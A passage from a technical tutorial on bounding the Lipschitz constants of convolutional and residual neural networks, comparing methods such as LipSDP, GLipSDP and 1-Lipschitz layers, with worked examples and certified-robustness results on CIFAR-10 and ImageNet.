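‖Δy‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + 2Σ T_i Δh_i(Δz_i − Δh_i) ≤ 0.

The sum cannot be negative, because each term is a non-negative number times a quantity that a slope condition makes non-negative. Dropping the sum leaves ‖Δy‖² ≤ L²‖Δx‖², so L is a sound bound.

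In the example, T_i = 2 for every neuron is enough. Let s_j = Δh_j + Δh_{j−1}. On a ring, ‖Δy‖² = 4‖Δh‖² − ‖s‖², and ΣΔh_jΔz_j = s·Δx. Adding the slope conditions then gives

‖Δy‖² ≤ 4‖Δh‖² − ‖s‖² + 4s·Δx − 4‖Δh‖² = 4s·Δx − ‖s‖² ≤ 4‖Δx‖².

The last step holds because ‖s − 2Δx‖² cannot be negative. So L ≤ 2, and the network reaches this value. If only one neuron is active, raising both of its pixels by 1 gives an input change of length √2. The neuron's value rises by 2, which changes one output by 2 and its neighbour by −2. This output change has length 2√2, twice that of the input change.

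### Why the multiplier must be diagonal

The 2019 paper offers one version of LipSDP with a multiplier per layer and another with a multiplier per neuron, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. A third version allowed T to be a full matrix with terms that link pairs of neurons. Sulehman and Mu (2024), in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, note that Pauli and colleagues disproved this version in 2021.

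Two neurons are enough to see the error. The pairwise terms require the slope condition to hold for differences between neurons:

(Δh₁ − Δh₂)((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose z₁ rises from 0 to 1 and z₂ rises from −2 to 0. Then Δz₁ = Δh₁ = 1, but Δz₂ = 2 and Δh₂ = 0. The left side is 1·(−1 − 1) = −2, so the condition fails. It would hold if both neurons had the same slope, but here their slopes are 1 and 0.

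A bound from the full-matrix version may therefore be lower than the true Lipschitz constant, so it cannot support a certificate. Whether a paper's "LipSDP" bound can support one depends on which version the paper used.

### Why unrolling runs out of memory

For a deeper network, LipSDP's matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. A convolution with 16 output channels on a 32×32 colour image has 16,384 output neurons, so the matrix for a network with one such hidden layer has 19,456 rows. Storing that matrix in full at eight bytes per entry takes 3 gigabytes, or about 58 gigabytes with five such layers.

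Most of the entries are zero, but an interior-point solver, the standard kind for semidefinite programs, also works with inverses, which are usually dense. According to Sulehman and Mu, a matrix with N rows and m equality constraints requires memory on the order of N² + m² and time per iteration on the order of N³m + N²m² + m³. They add that ordinary computers reach their limit when N exceeds a few hundred and m a few thousand. If m grows in proportion to N, doubling the height and width of the image multiplies the memory by 16 and the largest terms in the time per iteration by 256.

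The simplest workaround is to split the network into subnetworks, bound each one's Lipschitz constant with LipSDP and multiply the bounds. This is sound, but each split reintroduces some of the looseness of the norm product.

### Splitting by layer without losing anything

LipSDP's matrix links each layer only to its neighbours, so a set of smaller inequalities can replace it. For each layer k there is a symmetric matrix X_k that measures a change in the layer's output by the number Δh_kᵀX_kΔh_k. Each small inequality makes sure that this number does not grow from one layer to the next:

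```
[  X_{k−1}      −W_kᵀΛ_k   ]
[ −Λ_k·W_k    2Λ_k − X_k   ]  ⪰ 0
```

Here Λ_k holds layer k's slope multipliers, and ⪰ 0 means no eigenvalue is negative. The chain starts with X₀ = L²I and ends with the identity at the output. Combining the inequalities then gives ‖Δy‖² ≤ L²‖Δx‖².

If every X_k is a multiple of the identity, the chain bounds only the length of the change at each layer, and the result can be no better than the product of the norms. If X_k can be any symmetric matrix, the chain also accounts for the directions in which the change may be large. By induction over the layers, the small inequalities then have a solution exactly when LipSDP's large one does, so splitting by layer does not loosen the bound.

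Chordal-LipSDP (2022) uses the same pattern of zeros to replace the large constraint with an equivalent sum of smaller ones, so it gives the same bound as LipSDP. However, the smaller matrices have to agree where they overlap, which adds equality constraints. Sulehman and Mu warn that these can cancel the benefit of splitting the constraint. They also note that the method was tested only on dense networks with two inputs and at most 50 neurons per layer.

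Splitting by layer handles depth but not width. Two neighbouring layers of 16,384 neurons still need an inequality with 32,768 rows, or 8.6 gigabytes.

### A convolution as a dynamical system

Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, remove the dependence on image size with a tool from control theory. Consider a kernel that moves along a row of pixels and computes

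y_i = w₀u_i + w₁u_{i−1} + w₂u_{i−2}.

A program can do this by reading one pixel at a time if it remembers the previous two. Those two values are the state s_i, and the layer becomes

s_{i+1} = As_i + Bu_i, y_i = Cs_i + Du_i.

The matrices A, B, C and D are the same at every pixel. In two dimensions, the Roesser model uses one state that moves along each row and another that moves down each column. For a 3×3 kernel with c input and c′ output channels, the row state can hold the two previous pixels in the row, which takes 2c numbers. The column state carries partial sums from the two rows above, which takes 2c′ numbers.

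A Lipschitz bound now needs only one condition per layer. In one dimension it is

Δy_iᵀX_kΔy_i + Δs_{i+1}ᵀPΔs_{i+1} ≤ Δu_iᵀX_{k−1}Δu_i + Δs_iᵀPΔs_i,

where X_k and X_{k−1} relate only the channels at a single pixel, and P measures the change stored in the state. Adding the condition over all pixels cancels the P terms, apart from one at each end. The state starts at zero, and the term left over at the far end cannot be negative, so it can be dropped. What remains is a bound on the whole layer. The ReLU adds multipliers, as in LipSDP, but these too are the same at every pixel.

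For a 3×3 convolution from 16 to 16 channels, this inequality has 16 + 64 + 16 = 96 rows regardless of image size, compared with 32,768 for the unrolled layer on a 32×32 image.

The 2023 method, CLipSDP, puts the whole network into one large sparse inequality. Its successor, GLipSDP (2024), uses one inequality per layer. On a network with two convolutional layers of eight channels, LipSDP took over 5,000 times as long as GLipSDP, while CLipSDP was only slightly slower than GLipSDP. The gap between CLipSDP and GLipSDP grew as the networks got deeper.

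### What the structured version gives up

Sharing one set of multipliers across all pixels does not loosen the bound if the pixels form a ring and every layer is a convolution with stride 1. This is because averaging the slope multipliers of any LipSDP solution over all shifts of the image gives shared multipliers that satisfy the same inequality with the same L. Sharing can loosen the bound when the image has borders, as real images do, or when the network has dense layers, which treat each position differently.

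The restriction on X_k can loosen the bound more. GLipSDP uses the same small matrix at every pixel and has no terms between neighbouring pixels. In the example with one channel, X_k is therefore a single number, and the bound is 4, no better than the norm product. GLipSDP cannot use the fact that the first layer's output is smooth when it is largest. Any improvement over the norm product has to come from relations between channels.

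This also explains why, in GLipSDP's tests on 16-layer convolutional networks, grouping 2, 4, 8 or all 16 layers into one inequality gave the same bound as treating each layer separately. The single-layer version was also faster. The grouped inequality still has a separate P for each layer, so it cannot describe patterns that span both pixels and layers.

In two dimensions, P must also be block-diagonal, with one block for the row state and one for the column state, because the terms for each state cancel along its own direction. This restriction makes the condition sufficient but not necessary.

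Finally, the sum over all pixels treats the image as if it were surrounded by infinitely many zeros and counts every output that the kernel can produce. For the kernel (1, −1), it therefore gives a bound of 2 for every image size, although the norm on three pixels is at most 1.848.

### Results on convolutional classifiers

In the table, 2C2F is a network with two convolutional and two dense layers, and the other names follow the same pattern. LeNet-5 has two convolutional and three dense layers, with pooling. "In parts" means the method bounded several subnetworks and multiplied their bounds. Times in brackets are in seconds.

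| Network | GLipSDP | GLipSDP in parts | LipSDP in parts | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST LeNet-5 | 201.5 (126) | 237.8 (117) | 292.4 (17) | 423.7 |
| MNIST 2C2F | 7.04 (909) | 10.46 (329) | 9.63 (7,344) | 16.06 |
| MNIST 4C3F | out of memory | 556,400 (2,659) | 13,190,000 (638) | 16,240,000 |
| CIFAR-10 LeNet-5 | 3,183 (152) | 3,501 (97) | 3,135 (22) | 4,876 |
| CIFAR-10 6C2F | out of memory | 12,130,000 (8,729) | no result | 16,880,000 |

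The 2C2F row shows most clearly how much the structured treatment loosens the bound, because both methods split this network in the same place, between the convolutional and the dense layers. With this split, GLipSDP's bound is 9% higher than LipSDP's but takes 1/22 of the time to compute. GLipSDP can also handle the network without a split, which lowers its bound to 7.04.

Cutting the network into parts matters even more on 4C3F, where GLipSDP's bound is 24 times lower than LipSDP's. LipSDP had to treat each convolution separately, while GLipSDP kept all four together and cut only around the dense layers.

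LipSDP computes a slightly tighter bound than GLipSDP on the CIFAR-10 version of LeNet-5, and takes less time. That version uses max pooling, while the MNIST version uses average pooling. GLipSDP's developers suspect that their constraints for max pooling are too loose.

Dense layers remain a bottleneck. The first one takes every position of the last feature map as input, so the size of its inequality still grows with the size of the image. This may be why GLipSDP ran out of memory on 4C3F and 6C2F, which both have a dense layer of 512 neurons directly after the convolutions.

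A tighter global bound doesn't always give a useful certificate. For an image with a margin of 10, the formula m/(√2·L) gives a certified radius of 1.00 on 2C2F with the GLipSDP bound, compared with 0.44 from the norm product. On 6C2F, the same margin gives a radius below one millionth even with the best bound in the table.

### Cutting the image into patches

Sulehman and Mu handle wide layers by splitting the feature maps as well as the sequence of layers. Their method, dynamic convolutional partition, divides the output of a block of convolutions into a d×d grid of tiles and traces each tile back to the input patch that influences it. LipSDP or another method then bounds the Lipschitz constant of the small network between the patch and the tile.

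For example, two 3×3 convolutions with 16 channels on a 32×32 feature map can be split into a 4×4 grid of tiles. Each tile has 8×8 outputs and depends on at most 10×10 hidden positions and 12×12 input positions. That is at most 4,928 values across the three layers, instead of 49,152 without the split, so a matrix over them has about a hundred times fewer entries. The sixteen programs can also run in parallel. A search chooses the cuts so that every part stays within the solver's limits.

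If L_i is the bound for patch i, their theorem combines the results as

L ≤ (Σ L_i⁴)^(1/4).

The theorem is true, but for a different function from the original network. That function's input is a list of all the patches, so a pixel shared by four patches appears four times and counts four times towards the length of the input, rather than once as in the real image.

A small independent calculation shows that the formula can give too low a value. Take a 3×3 image and a 2×2 kernel of ones without padding, and cut the four outputs into four tiles. Each output adds up four pixels, so every L_i is 2, and the formula gives (4·2⁴)^(1/4) = 2.83. But the image

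```
1  2  1
2  4  2
1  2  1
```

has length 6, and each of the four outputs is 9, which gives an output of length 18. The layer's norm is therefore at least 3, and in fact exactly 3.

The repair is short. Let m be the largest number of patches that share a pixel. The squared lengths of the changes in all patches add up to at most m times the squared length of the change in the image, so

L ≤ √m · max L_i.

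In the example, all four patches contain the centre pixel, so the bound is √4·2 = 4. A slightly sharper version adds up L_i² over the patches that contain each pixel and takes the square root of the largest sum.

The original formula still gives a valid bound in some cases. If all patches have the same bound L_i, it gives √d·L_i, while the repaired bound is 2L_i when at most four patches share a pixel. The original value can then be too low for 2×2 or 3×3 grids, but it is valid for grids of 4×4 or larger. If the L_i differ, a finer grid may not be enough. A result computed with the original formula is valid if the formula's value for each block is at least √m times the largest L_i in that block.

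The repaired bound makes the method less attractive because each block the method cuts into tiles can multiply the bound by 2, and three blocks can multiply it by 8. On LeNet-5 and 2C2F, GLipSDP and the norm product differ by a factor of at most 2.3. Cutting by width therefore makes most sense for a single wide block that the solver cannot otherwise handle.

### Computing the chain layer by layer

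The chain of matrices X_k also leads to bounds that need no large semidefinite program. Start with X₀ = I. For any choice of multipliers Λ_k that keeps the result positive definite, the largest X_k that the layer's inequality allows is

X_k = 2Λ_k − Λ_kW_kX_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀΛ_k.

At the last linear layer, L² is the largest eigenvalue of W X⁻¹Wᵀ, where X is the matrix from the previous layer. Every permitted choice of Λ_k gives a sound bound, and the choice affects only how tight the bound is.

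ECLipsE (2024) chooses the multipliers by solving a small optimization problem for each layer in turn, while ECLipsE-Fast uses a closed formula. One natural closed formula sets Λ_k = λI with λ = 1/‖W_kX_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀ‖, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of X_k as large as possible.

This choice is based only on the layers up to k, so it can be poor for the network as a whole. In the example with kernels (1, 1) and (1, −1), it gives λ = 1/4 and L ≤ 2.83. With λ = 0.49 the bound is 2.02, and it approaches the exact value as λ approaches 1/2.

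| Method | Bound in the example |
|---|---|
| Product of norms | 4 |
| GLipSDP | 4 |
| LipLT | 3 |
| Chain with λ = 1/4 | 2.83 |
| Chain with λ = 0.49 | 2.02 |
| LipSDP | 2 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 2 |

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, address this weakness by deriving further closed formulas from more general choices of the multipliers. They combine these formulas into bounds that outperform ECLipsE-Fast and also need no solver.

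In a wide convolutional layer, X_k is still too large to store or invert directly. The frequency matrices from the previous section solve this problem for circular padding. If each channel has one multiplier, X_k is shift-invariant, and the recursion separates into one small calculation per frequency:

X_k(θ) = 2Λ_k − Λ_kP_k(θ)X_{k−1}(θ)⁻¹P_k(θ)*Λ_k.

Each of these matrices has only as many rows as the layer has channels, and each layer needs the same number of matrices as it does for computing its own norm. With a stride of s, the term P_kX_{k−1}⁻¹P_k* is replaced by its average over the s² frequencies that are indistinguishable after subsampling.

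Extending the bound to zero padding requires only the slightly larger ring that the previous section used for single layers. On this ring, the neurons outside the image always output zero, so their change Δh is zero and satisfies Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0 for any Δz. The slope conditions therefore still hold, and the bound covers the zero-padded network. LipLT's bound also applies to zero padding for the same reason.

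A dense layer after the convolutions is also manageable. If it has 512 neurons, WX⁻¹Wᵀ is a 512×512 matrix, and a program can apply X⁻¹ to each row of W with Fourier transforms. Unlike GLipSDP, this version keeps relations between neighbouring pixels.

### First-order solvers

Another option is to keep LipSDP's inequality but replace the interior-point solver. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) turn the program into an eigenvalue problem, which gradient-based first-order methods can solve with far less memory. They scale the computation to ImageNet networks.

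The idea is to allow small violations of the inequality and add a penalty for them. Let M be LipSDP's matrix for some trial values of L² and T, and let μ be its largest eigenvalue, or zero if that is negative. For an input change of length 1, the combined vector of the changes in the input and all hidden neurons has squared length at most

R = 1 + ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²‖W₁‖² + …,

with one term for each hidden layer. It follows that ‖Δy‖² ≤ L² + μR. This holds for any non-negative multipliers, so the solver can stop early and still have a sound bound.

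Finding μ takes only products of M with vectors, which a program can compute as convolutions without writing out the matrix.

One difficulty is that R can be enormous in a deep network, so even a tiny violation can ruin the bound. Another is that common methods for finding the largest eigenvalue approach it from below, as power iteration does, so a certificate needs a guaranteed upper bound on μ.

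### One region or another norm

LipSDP allows every neuron any slope from 0 to 1, because its bound must hold for all inputs. For a single perturbation ball, intermediate bounds can show that many neurons are stable. This fixes their slopes at 0 or 1 and can make the local Lipschitz constant much smaller than the global one.

But the stable neurons are at different positions for each image, so a convolutional layer no longer acts the same way at every pixel. Neither GLipSDP's small inequality nor the frequency matrices can then include the extra information. A user has to choose between a structured global bound and a local bound that needs an unrolled matrix or a first-order solver.

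For ℓ∞ perturbations, polynomial methods can bound the Lipschitz constant directly instead of converting from a Euclidean bound. LiPopt bounds local Lipschitz constants by treating the slope of each ReLU as a variable between 0 and 1. The gradient of an output is then a polynomial in these slopes, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries bounds how fast the output can change in the ℓ∞ norm. Linear programs give upper bounds on the maximum of such a polynomial.

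The first section's output y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has gradient (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. The sum of the gradient's absolute values is 2·max(d₁, d₂), which is at most 2. This gives the exact bound y ≤ 2 over the box [−1, 1]², whereas the product of spectral norms gave 2.83.

Sparse connections help here too, because the slopes of two neurons appear in the same term only if some path through the network passes through both. In a convolutional network, most combinations of slopes therefore never appear. The number of terms still grows quickly with depth, and once a dense layer joins all positions, a single class score depends on paths from the whole image.

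## Lipschitz bounds for residual blocks

The Lipschitz bounds described so far apply to plain chains of layers. For a residual block y = x + f(x), the usual bound adds the Lipschitz constants of the two paths. The skip connection has constant 1 and f has constant L(f), so the block's constant is at most 1 + L(f).

### How the generic bound compounds

If L(f) = 0.5, the bound is 1.5 per block. Over twenty such blocks, it grows to 1.5^20, or about 3,300. The bound never falls below 1, so it can't be used to prove that a block shrinks distances.

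*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou et al., 2023) explains why the bound 1 + L(f) is usually loose. It is exact only if the input change that the block stretches most keeps its direction, which is unlikely because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. If the changes on the two paths were always orthogonal, a block with L(f) = 0.5 would stretch a change by at most √1.25 ≈ 1.12, and twenty such blocks by at most about 9.3. A verifier can't assume orthogonality, but the example shows how much the bound may overstate the stretch.

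The changes in x and f(x) can even oppose each other. The block y = x − ReLU(x) has slope 1 for negative x and slope 0 for positive x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the generic bound 1 + L(f) is 2. For y = x + ReLU(x), the same bound is exact. Since L(f) = 1 in both blocks, any valid bound based on L(f) alone must be at least 2 for both. A tighter bound for the first block has to use how f(x) changes relative to x.

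### Splitting the ReLU

The substitution behind LipLT, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, already captures some of this. For a block with one hidden layer and no biases, y = x + W₂ReLU(W₁x), it gives

y = (I + ½W₂W₁)x + ½W₂|W₁x|,

and therefore

L ≤ ‖I + ½W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

Biases don't change the result. The bound never exceeds 1 + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, because its first norm is at most 1 + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. For x − ReLU(x), the bound is ½ + ½ = 1, which is exact.

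For convolutions with circular padding and stride 1, the first term depends only on the frequency matrices I + ½P₂(θ)P₁(θ), so Gram iteration applies as it does to a single layer. The enlarged ring used for single layers also handles zero padding here.

The split still bounds its two terms separately, so their sum can be too large. For example, the block y₁ = x₁ − 2ReLU(x₁), y₂ = x₂ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since x₁ − 2ReLU(x₁) = −|x₁|. The split gives a bound of 2 because it adds the maximum of the first term, which occurs for changes in x₂, to the maximum of the second, which occurs for changes in x₁.

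### The matrix inequality for a block

A semidefinite condition can account for both terms at once. As in the layer-by-layer version of LipSDP, let the matrices X_{k−1} and X_k measure changes before and after the block. The goal is to prove

ΔyᵀX_kΔy ≤ ΔxᵀX_{k−1}Δx.

Here Δy = Δx + W₂Δh, where Δh is the change in the hidden neurons and Δz = W₁Δx is the change in their pre-activations. The slope condition says that Δh_i(Δz_i − Δh_i) is never negative. It is therefore enough to find multipliers Λ_i ≥ 0 for which

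Δxᵀ X_{k−1} Δx − (Δx + W₂Δh)ᵀ X_k (Δx + W₂Δh) − 2ΣΛ_iΔh_i(Δz_i − Δh_i) ≥ 0

for all Δx and Δh. Expanding the products and collecting the terms gives

```
[ X_{k−1} − X_k         −W₁ᵀΛ − X_k·W₂   ]
[ −Λ·W₁ − W₂ᵀ·X_k     2Λ − W₂ᵀ·X_k·W₂   ]  ⪰ 0
```

*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) uses this inequality in GLipSDP. The skip connection adds −X_k in the top left corner and −X_kW₂ in the off-diagonal blocks. The off-diagonal terms allow the two paths to cancel.

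To bound a single block, set X_k = I and X_{k−1} = L²I. For x − ReLU(x), W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, so the matrix is

```
[ L² − 1     1 − Λ  ]
[ 1 − Λ     2Λ − 1  ]
```

With Λ = 1, the off-diagonal entries are zero, and the condition holds exactly when L ≥ 1. For x + ReLU(x), the off-diagonal entries are −1 − Λ, and the best multiplier is Λ = 2, which gives L = 2. The inequality gives the exact constant for both blocks.

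| Block | True constant | 1 + L(f) | Split ReLU | Matrix inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − ReLU(x) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x + ReLU(x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x − 2ReLU(x) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ − 2ReLU(x₁), x₂) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The matrix inequality is never looser than the split bound or the generic bound computed from ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. Both use only the equally weighted sum of the slope conditions, and the matrix inequality gives the best bound that follows from that sum, even when every neuron has the same multiplier. Its drawback is that the full matrix is large, with one row per input and one per hidden neuron of the block.

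### Results on 18-layer residual networks

Pauli and colleagues tested GLipSDP on two 18-layer residual networks, each with eight residual blocks of two layers. One is fully connected with 64 neurons per layer, and the other uses 3×3 convolutions with 16 channels. Weight decay during training kept their Lipschitz constants fairly low. The lower bounds in the table come from an empirical search, so the true constant lies between the first two numbers in each row.

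| Network | Empirical lower bound | GLipSDP | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13.3 | 13.6 | 26.0 |
| Convolutional | 15.3 | 101.4 | 343.1 |

On the fully connected network, GLipSDP's bound is within about 2% of the true constant. On the convolutional network, its bound is less than a third of the norm product but still 6.6 times the lower bound. GLipSDP also beat LipLT in these experiments, although LipLT can't handle pooling layers such as those in the convolutional network.

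Much of the difference probably comes from the restrictions that make GLipSDP practical for convolutions, such as using the same small matrix at every pixel. The convolutional network also has a max-pooling layer after its first convolution, which forces the matrix there to be diagonal. A weak search for the lower bound could also explain some of the gap.

### A better bound or a network that is easier to bound

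GLipSDP tightens the bound on a trained network without changing it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, warns that a tighter bound alone may not make certificates large enough to be useful, because ordinary training doesn't push the decision boundary away from the images.

For the convolutional network above, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (the usual benchmark) with the formula m/(√2·L) requires a margin m of about 68 if L is the norm product and about 20 if L is the GLipSDP bound. Even the exact Lipschitz constant, which is at least 15.3, would require a margin of at least 3.

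The alternative is to design blocks with tight bounds and train the network to produce large margins relative to those bounds. The verifier must still use the bound derived for that design. The convex potential layers described next have Lipschitz constant 1, but the generic rule gives a bound of up to 3 per block, or about 3.5 billion over twenty blocks, so a verifier that used it would certify almost nothing.

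### Blocks that never expand distances

Meunier and colleagues introduced the convex potential layer in 2022. In the form given by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, with a bias added, it computes

y = x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1. The two linear maps on the residual path share the same weights, with one transposed.

To see why the layer never increases a distance, write c = 2/‖W‖², so that Δy = Δx − cWᵀΔh. Then

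‖Δy‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 2cΔz·Δh + c²‖WᵀΔh‖².

The last term is at most c²‖W‖²‖Δh‖², which equals 2c‖Δh‖² by the choice of c. This leaves

‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 2cΣΔh_i(Δz_i − Δh_i) ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

where the final step is the slope condition. The same proof is a solution of the matrix inequality: with X_{k−1} = X_k = I and Λ = cI, the off-diagonal blocks cancel, and the lower right block has no negative eigenvalue because c‖W‖² = 2.

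The layer's name comes from treating it as a gradient descent step. For ReLU, Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of the convex function ½Σ ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)², where w_i is row i of W. Because the function is convex and its gradient has Lipschitz constant at most ‖W‖², a gradient descent step of size up to 2/‖W‖² never moves two points further apart.

If W is a convolution, Wᵀ is the matching transposed convolution, and ‖W‖ must be the norm of the whole convolution, not of the reshaped kernel. Overestimating this norm only makes the step smaller, but underestimating it can invalidate the certificate. For example, if W = 1 and the estimated norm is 0.8, the layer becomes x − 3.125ReLU(x), which multiplies distances between positive inputs by 2.125. The finished network therefore needs a guaranteed upper bound on the norm, for example from Gram iteration.

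### A separate step size for each neuron

The factor 2/‖W‖² is the same for every neuron, so one neuron with large weights reduces the effect of all the others. Araujo and colleagues (2023) generalise the layer by allowing a different factor for each neuron. Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, has the form

y = x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Repeating the calculation above gives

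‖Δy‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4ΣΔz_iΔh_i/T_i + 4‖WᵀT⁻¹Δh‖².

If T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, the last term is at most 4ΣΔh_i²/T_i. The slope conditions then give ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖ again. Setting T = ‖W‖²I gives the convex potential layer.

SLL uses

T_i = Σ_j |(WWᵀ)_ij|·q_j/q_i,

where the q_i are positive numbers that the network learns. After rescaling rows and columns by q, each diagonal entry of T − WWᵀ is at least as large as the absolute values of the other entries in its row added together. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so the condition holds for every choice of weights. The formula needs no power iteration and is valid at every step of training.

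Take a layer with two neurons that compute ReLU(2x₁) and ReLU(x₂/2). Its norm is 2, so the convex potential layer gives

y₁ = x₁ − 2ReLU(x₁), y₂ = x₂ − 0.125ReLU(x₂).

The second neuron has almost no effect. With q₁ = q₂, SLL has T₁ = 4 and T₂ = 0.25, which gives y₂ = x₂ − 2ReLU(x₂). Both neurons then have their full effect, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is still 1.

SLL doesn't always allow larger steps. The largest T_i is at least ‖W‖², and it can be much larger when WWᵀ has many entries of mixed sign, because the absolute values add up even though the entries themselves partly cancel.

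A bound of 1 per block would still be loose for a network whose blocks shrink most distances. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that layers of both kinds become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. Such layers preserve most distances, so the product of the bounds stays close to the true constant.

### LiResNet's linear block

Hu, Zou and colleagues avoid the problem of opposing paths by removing the activation from inside the block. A block of their LiResNet computes

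y = x + Wx,

where W is a convolution, and applies an activation only after the addition. The whole block is linear, so its exact Lipschitz constant is ‖I + W‖. If W = −0.5·I, this is 0.5, while the generic bound is 1.5.

A small convolution shows the same effect. The kernel (¼, −½, ¼) has norm 1 on long rows of pixels, so the generic bound for the residual block is 1 + 1 = 2. The skip connection adds 1 to the central weight, which gives the kernel (¼, ½, ¼), a blur with norm 1. In general, the program adds 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself, then computes the norm of the resulting convolution.

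This step leaves no skip connections, so the trained network is a plain chain of convolutions and activations. Any method for plain networks can then analyse it, including backsubstitution with windows.

Between blocks, LiResNet uses the MinMax activation, which sorts values in pairs and has Lipschitz constant 1. Unlike ReLU, MinMax also preserves the length of gradients as they pass back through the network, which makes deep 1-Lipschitz networks easier to train.

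LiResNet computes its norms with power iteration, which can underestimate them. A 1% underestimate in each of twelve blocks would overstate the certified radius by about 13%.

### Training against the bound

LiResNet builds on GloRo, a training method that includes the Lipschitz bound in the loss. Let K be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of all layers before the last, and let w_i be the last layer's weights for class i. The difference between the scores of classes j and i then changes at a rate of at most K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖·K. This bound is at least as tight as the general bound √2·L when L, the Lipschitz bound for the whole network, is K times the norm of the last layer.

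To certify a prediction j at radius ε, GloRo adds εK_ji to the score of every other class i and checks that j still has the highest score. Its original loss acts mainly on the closest competing class, which changes often when there are many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed from one epoch to the next for over 30% of images early in training, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

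Hu, Zou and colleagues introduce a loss called EMMA, which raises the scores of all incorrect classes at once. For each class, it uses the radius that the network already certifies against that class, capped at ε, so training first favors correct predictions and then robust ones. EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny ImageNet, but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10.

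The next table compares the certified accuracy of three architectures of equal width at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. All three were trained with GloRo and EMMA on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

| Blocks | Plain convolutional | Conventional residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

LiResNet has an advantage over the plain network because its skip connections make a deep network easier to train. The advantage can't come from a tighter bound, since each block can be rewritten as a single convolution whose norm can be computed exactly.

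The comparison with conventional residual blocks is harder to interpret because those networks were both trained and certified with the generic bound 1 + L(f). Some of their uncertified predictions may be robust, and a tighter bound could certify more predictions. The 60% therefore does not measure how robust conventional residual networks can be.

### Orthogonal blocks and the best certified accuracies

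Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, replace LiResNet's regularised convolutions with the matrix

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. The matrix subtracts twice the part of x that lies in the space spanned by V's columns, which reflects x and leaves its length unchanged. This too has the form x + f(x). Here L(f) = 2, so the generic bound is 3, while the true constant is exactly 1.

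For a convolution, Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros to limit wrap-around at the edges, then apply the formula to each frequency matrix. Cropping the output cannot increase its norm, so the bound remains sound.

Some layers described as orthogonal are only approximately orthogonal. Lai and colleagues note that an earlier method, SOC, truncates an infinite series, so the Lipschitz constants of its layers can exceed 1. Another method, LOT, can lose orthogonality through numerical errors even at 64-bit precision. Computing the norms of the finished layers reveals such errors.

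Their network, BRONet, also uses a loss that puts less weight on images that already have a large margin. The table gives their comparison for ℓ2 perturbations. The LiResNet in the table is a later version of the 2023 network, and "generated images" are extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
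| CIFAR-10, convex potential layers | none | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL | none | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | none | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | none | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 4 million | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 4 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet, LiResNet | none | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
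| ImageNet, BRONet | none | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, LiResNet | 2 million | 50.9% | 38.4% | 27.6% | 18.9% |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

These radii are small. Within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can change a single pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each.

The ranking depends on the radius. Without generated images, SLL is behind LiResNet and BRONet at 36/255 but ahead of both at 108/255. It also classifies fewer unaltered images correctly. Hu, Zou and colleagues give SLL 65.8% at 36/255 rather than 64.8%, so a one-point difference between papers means little.

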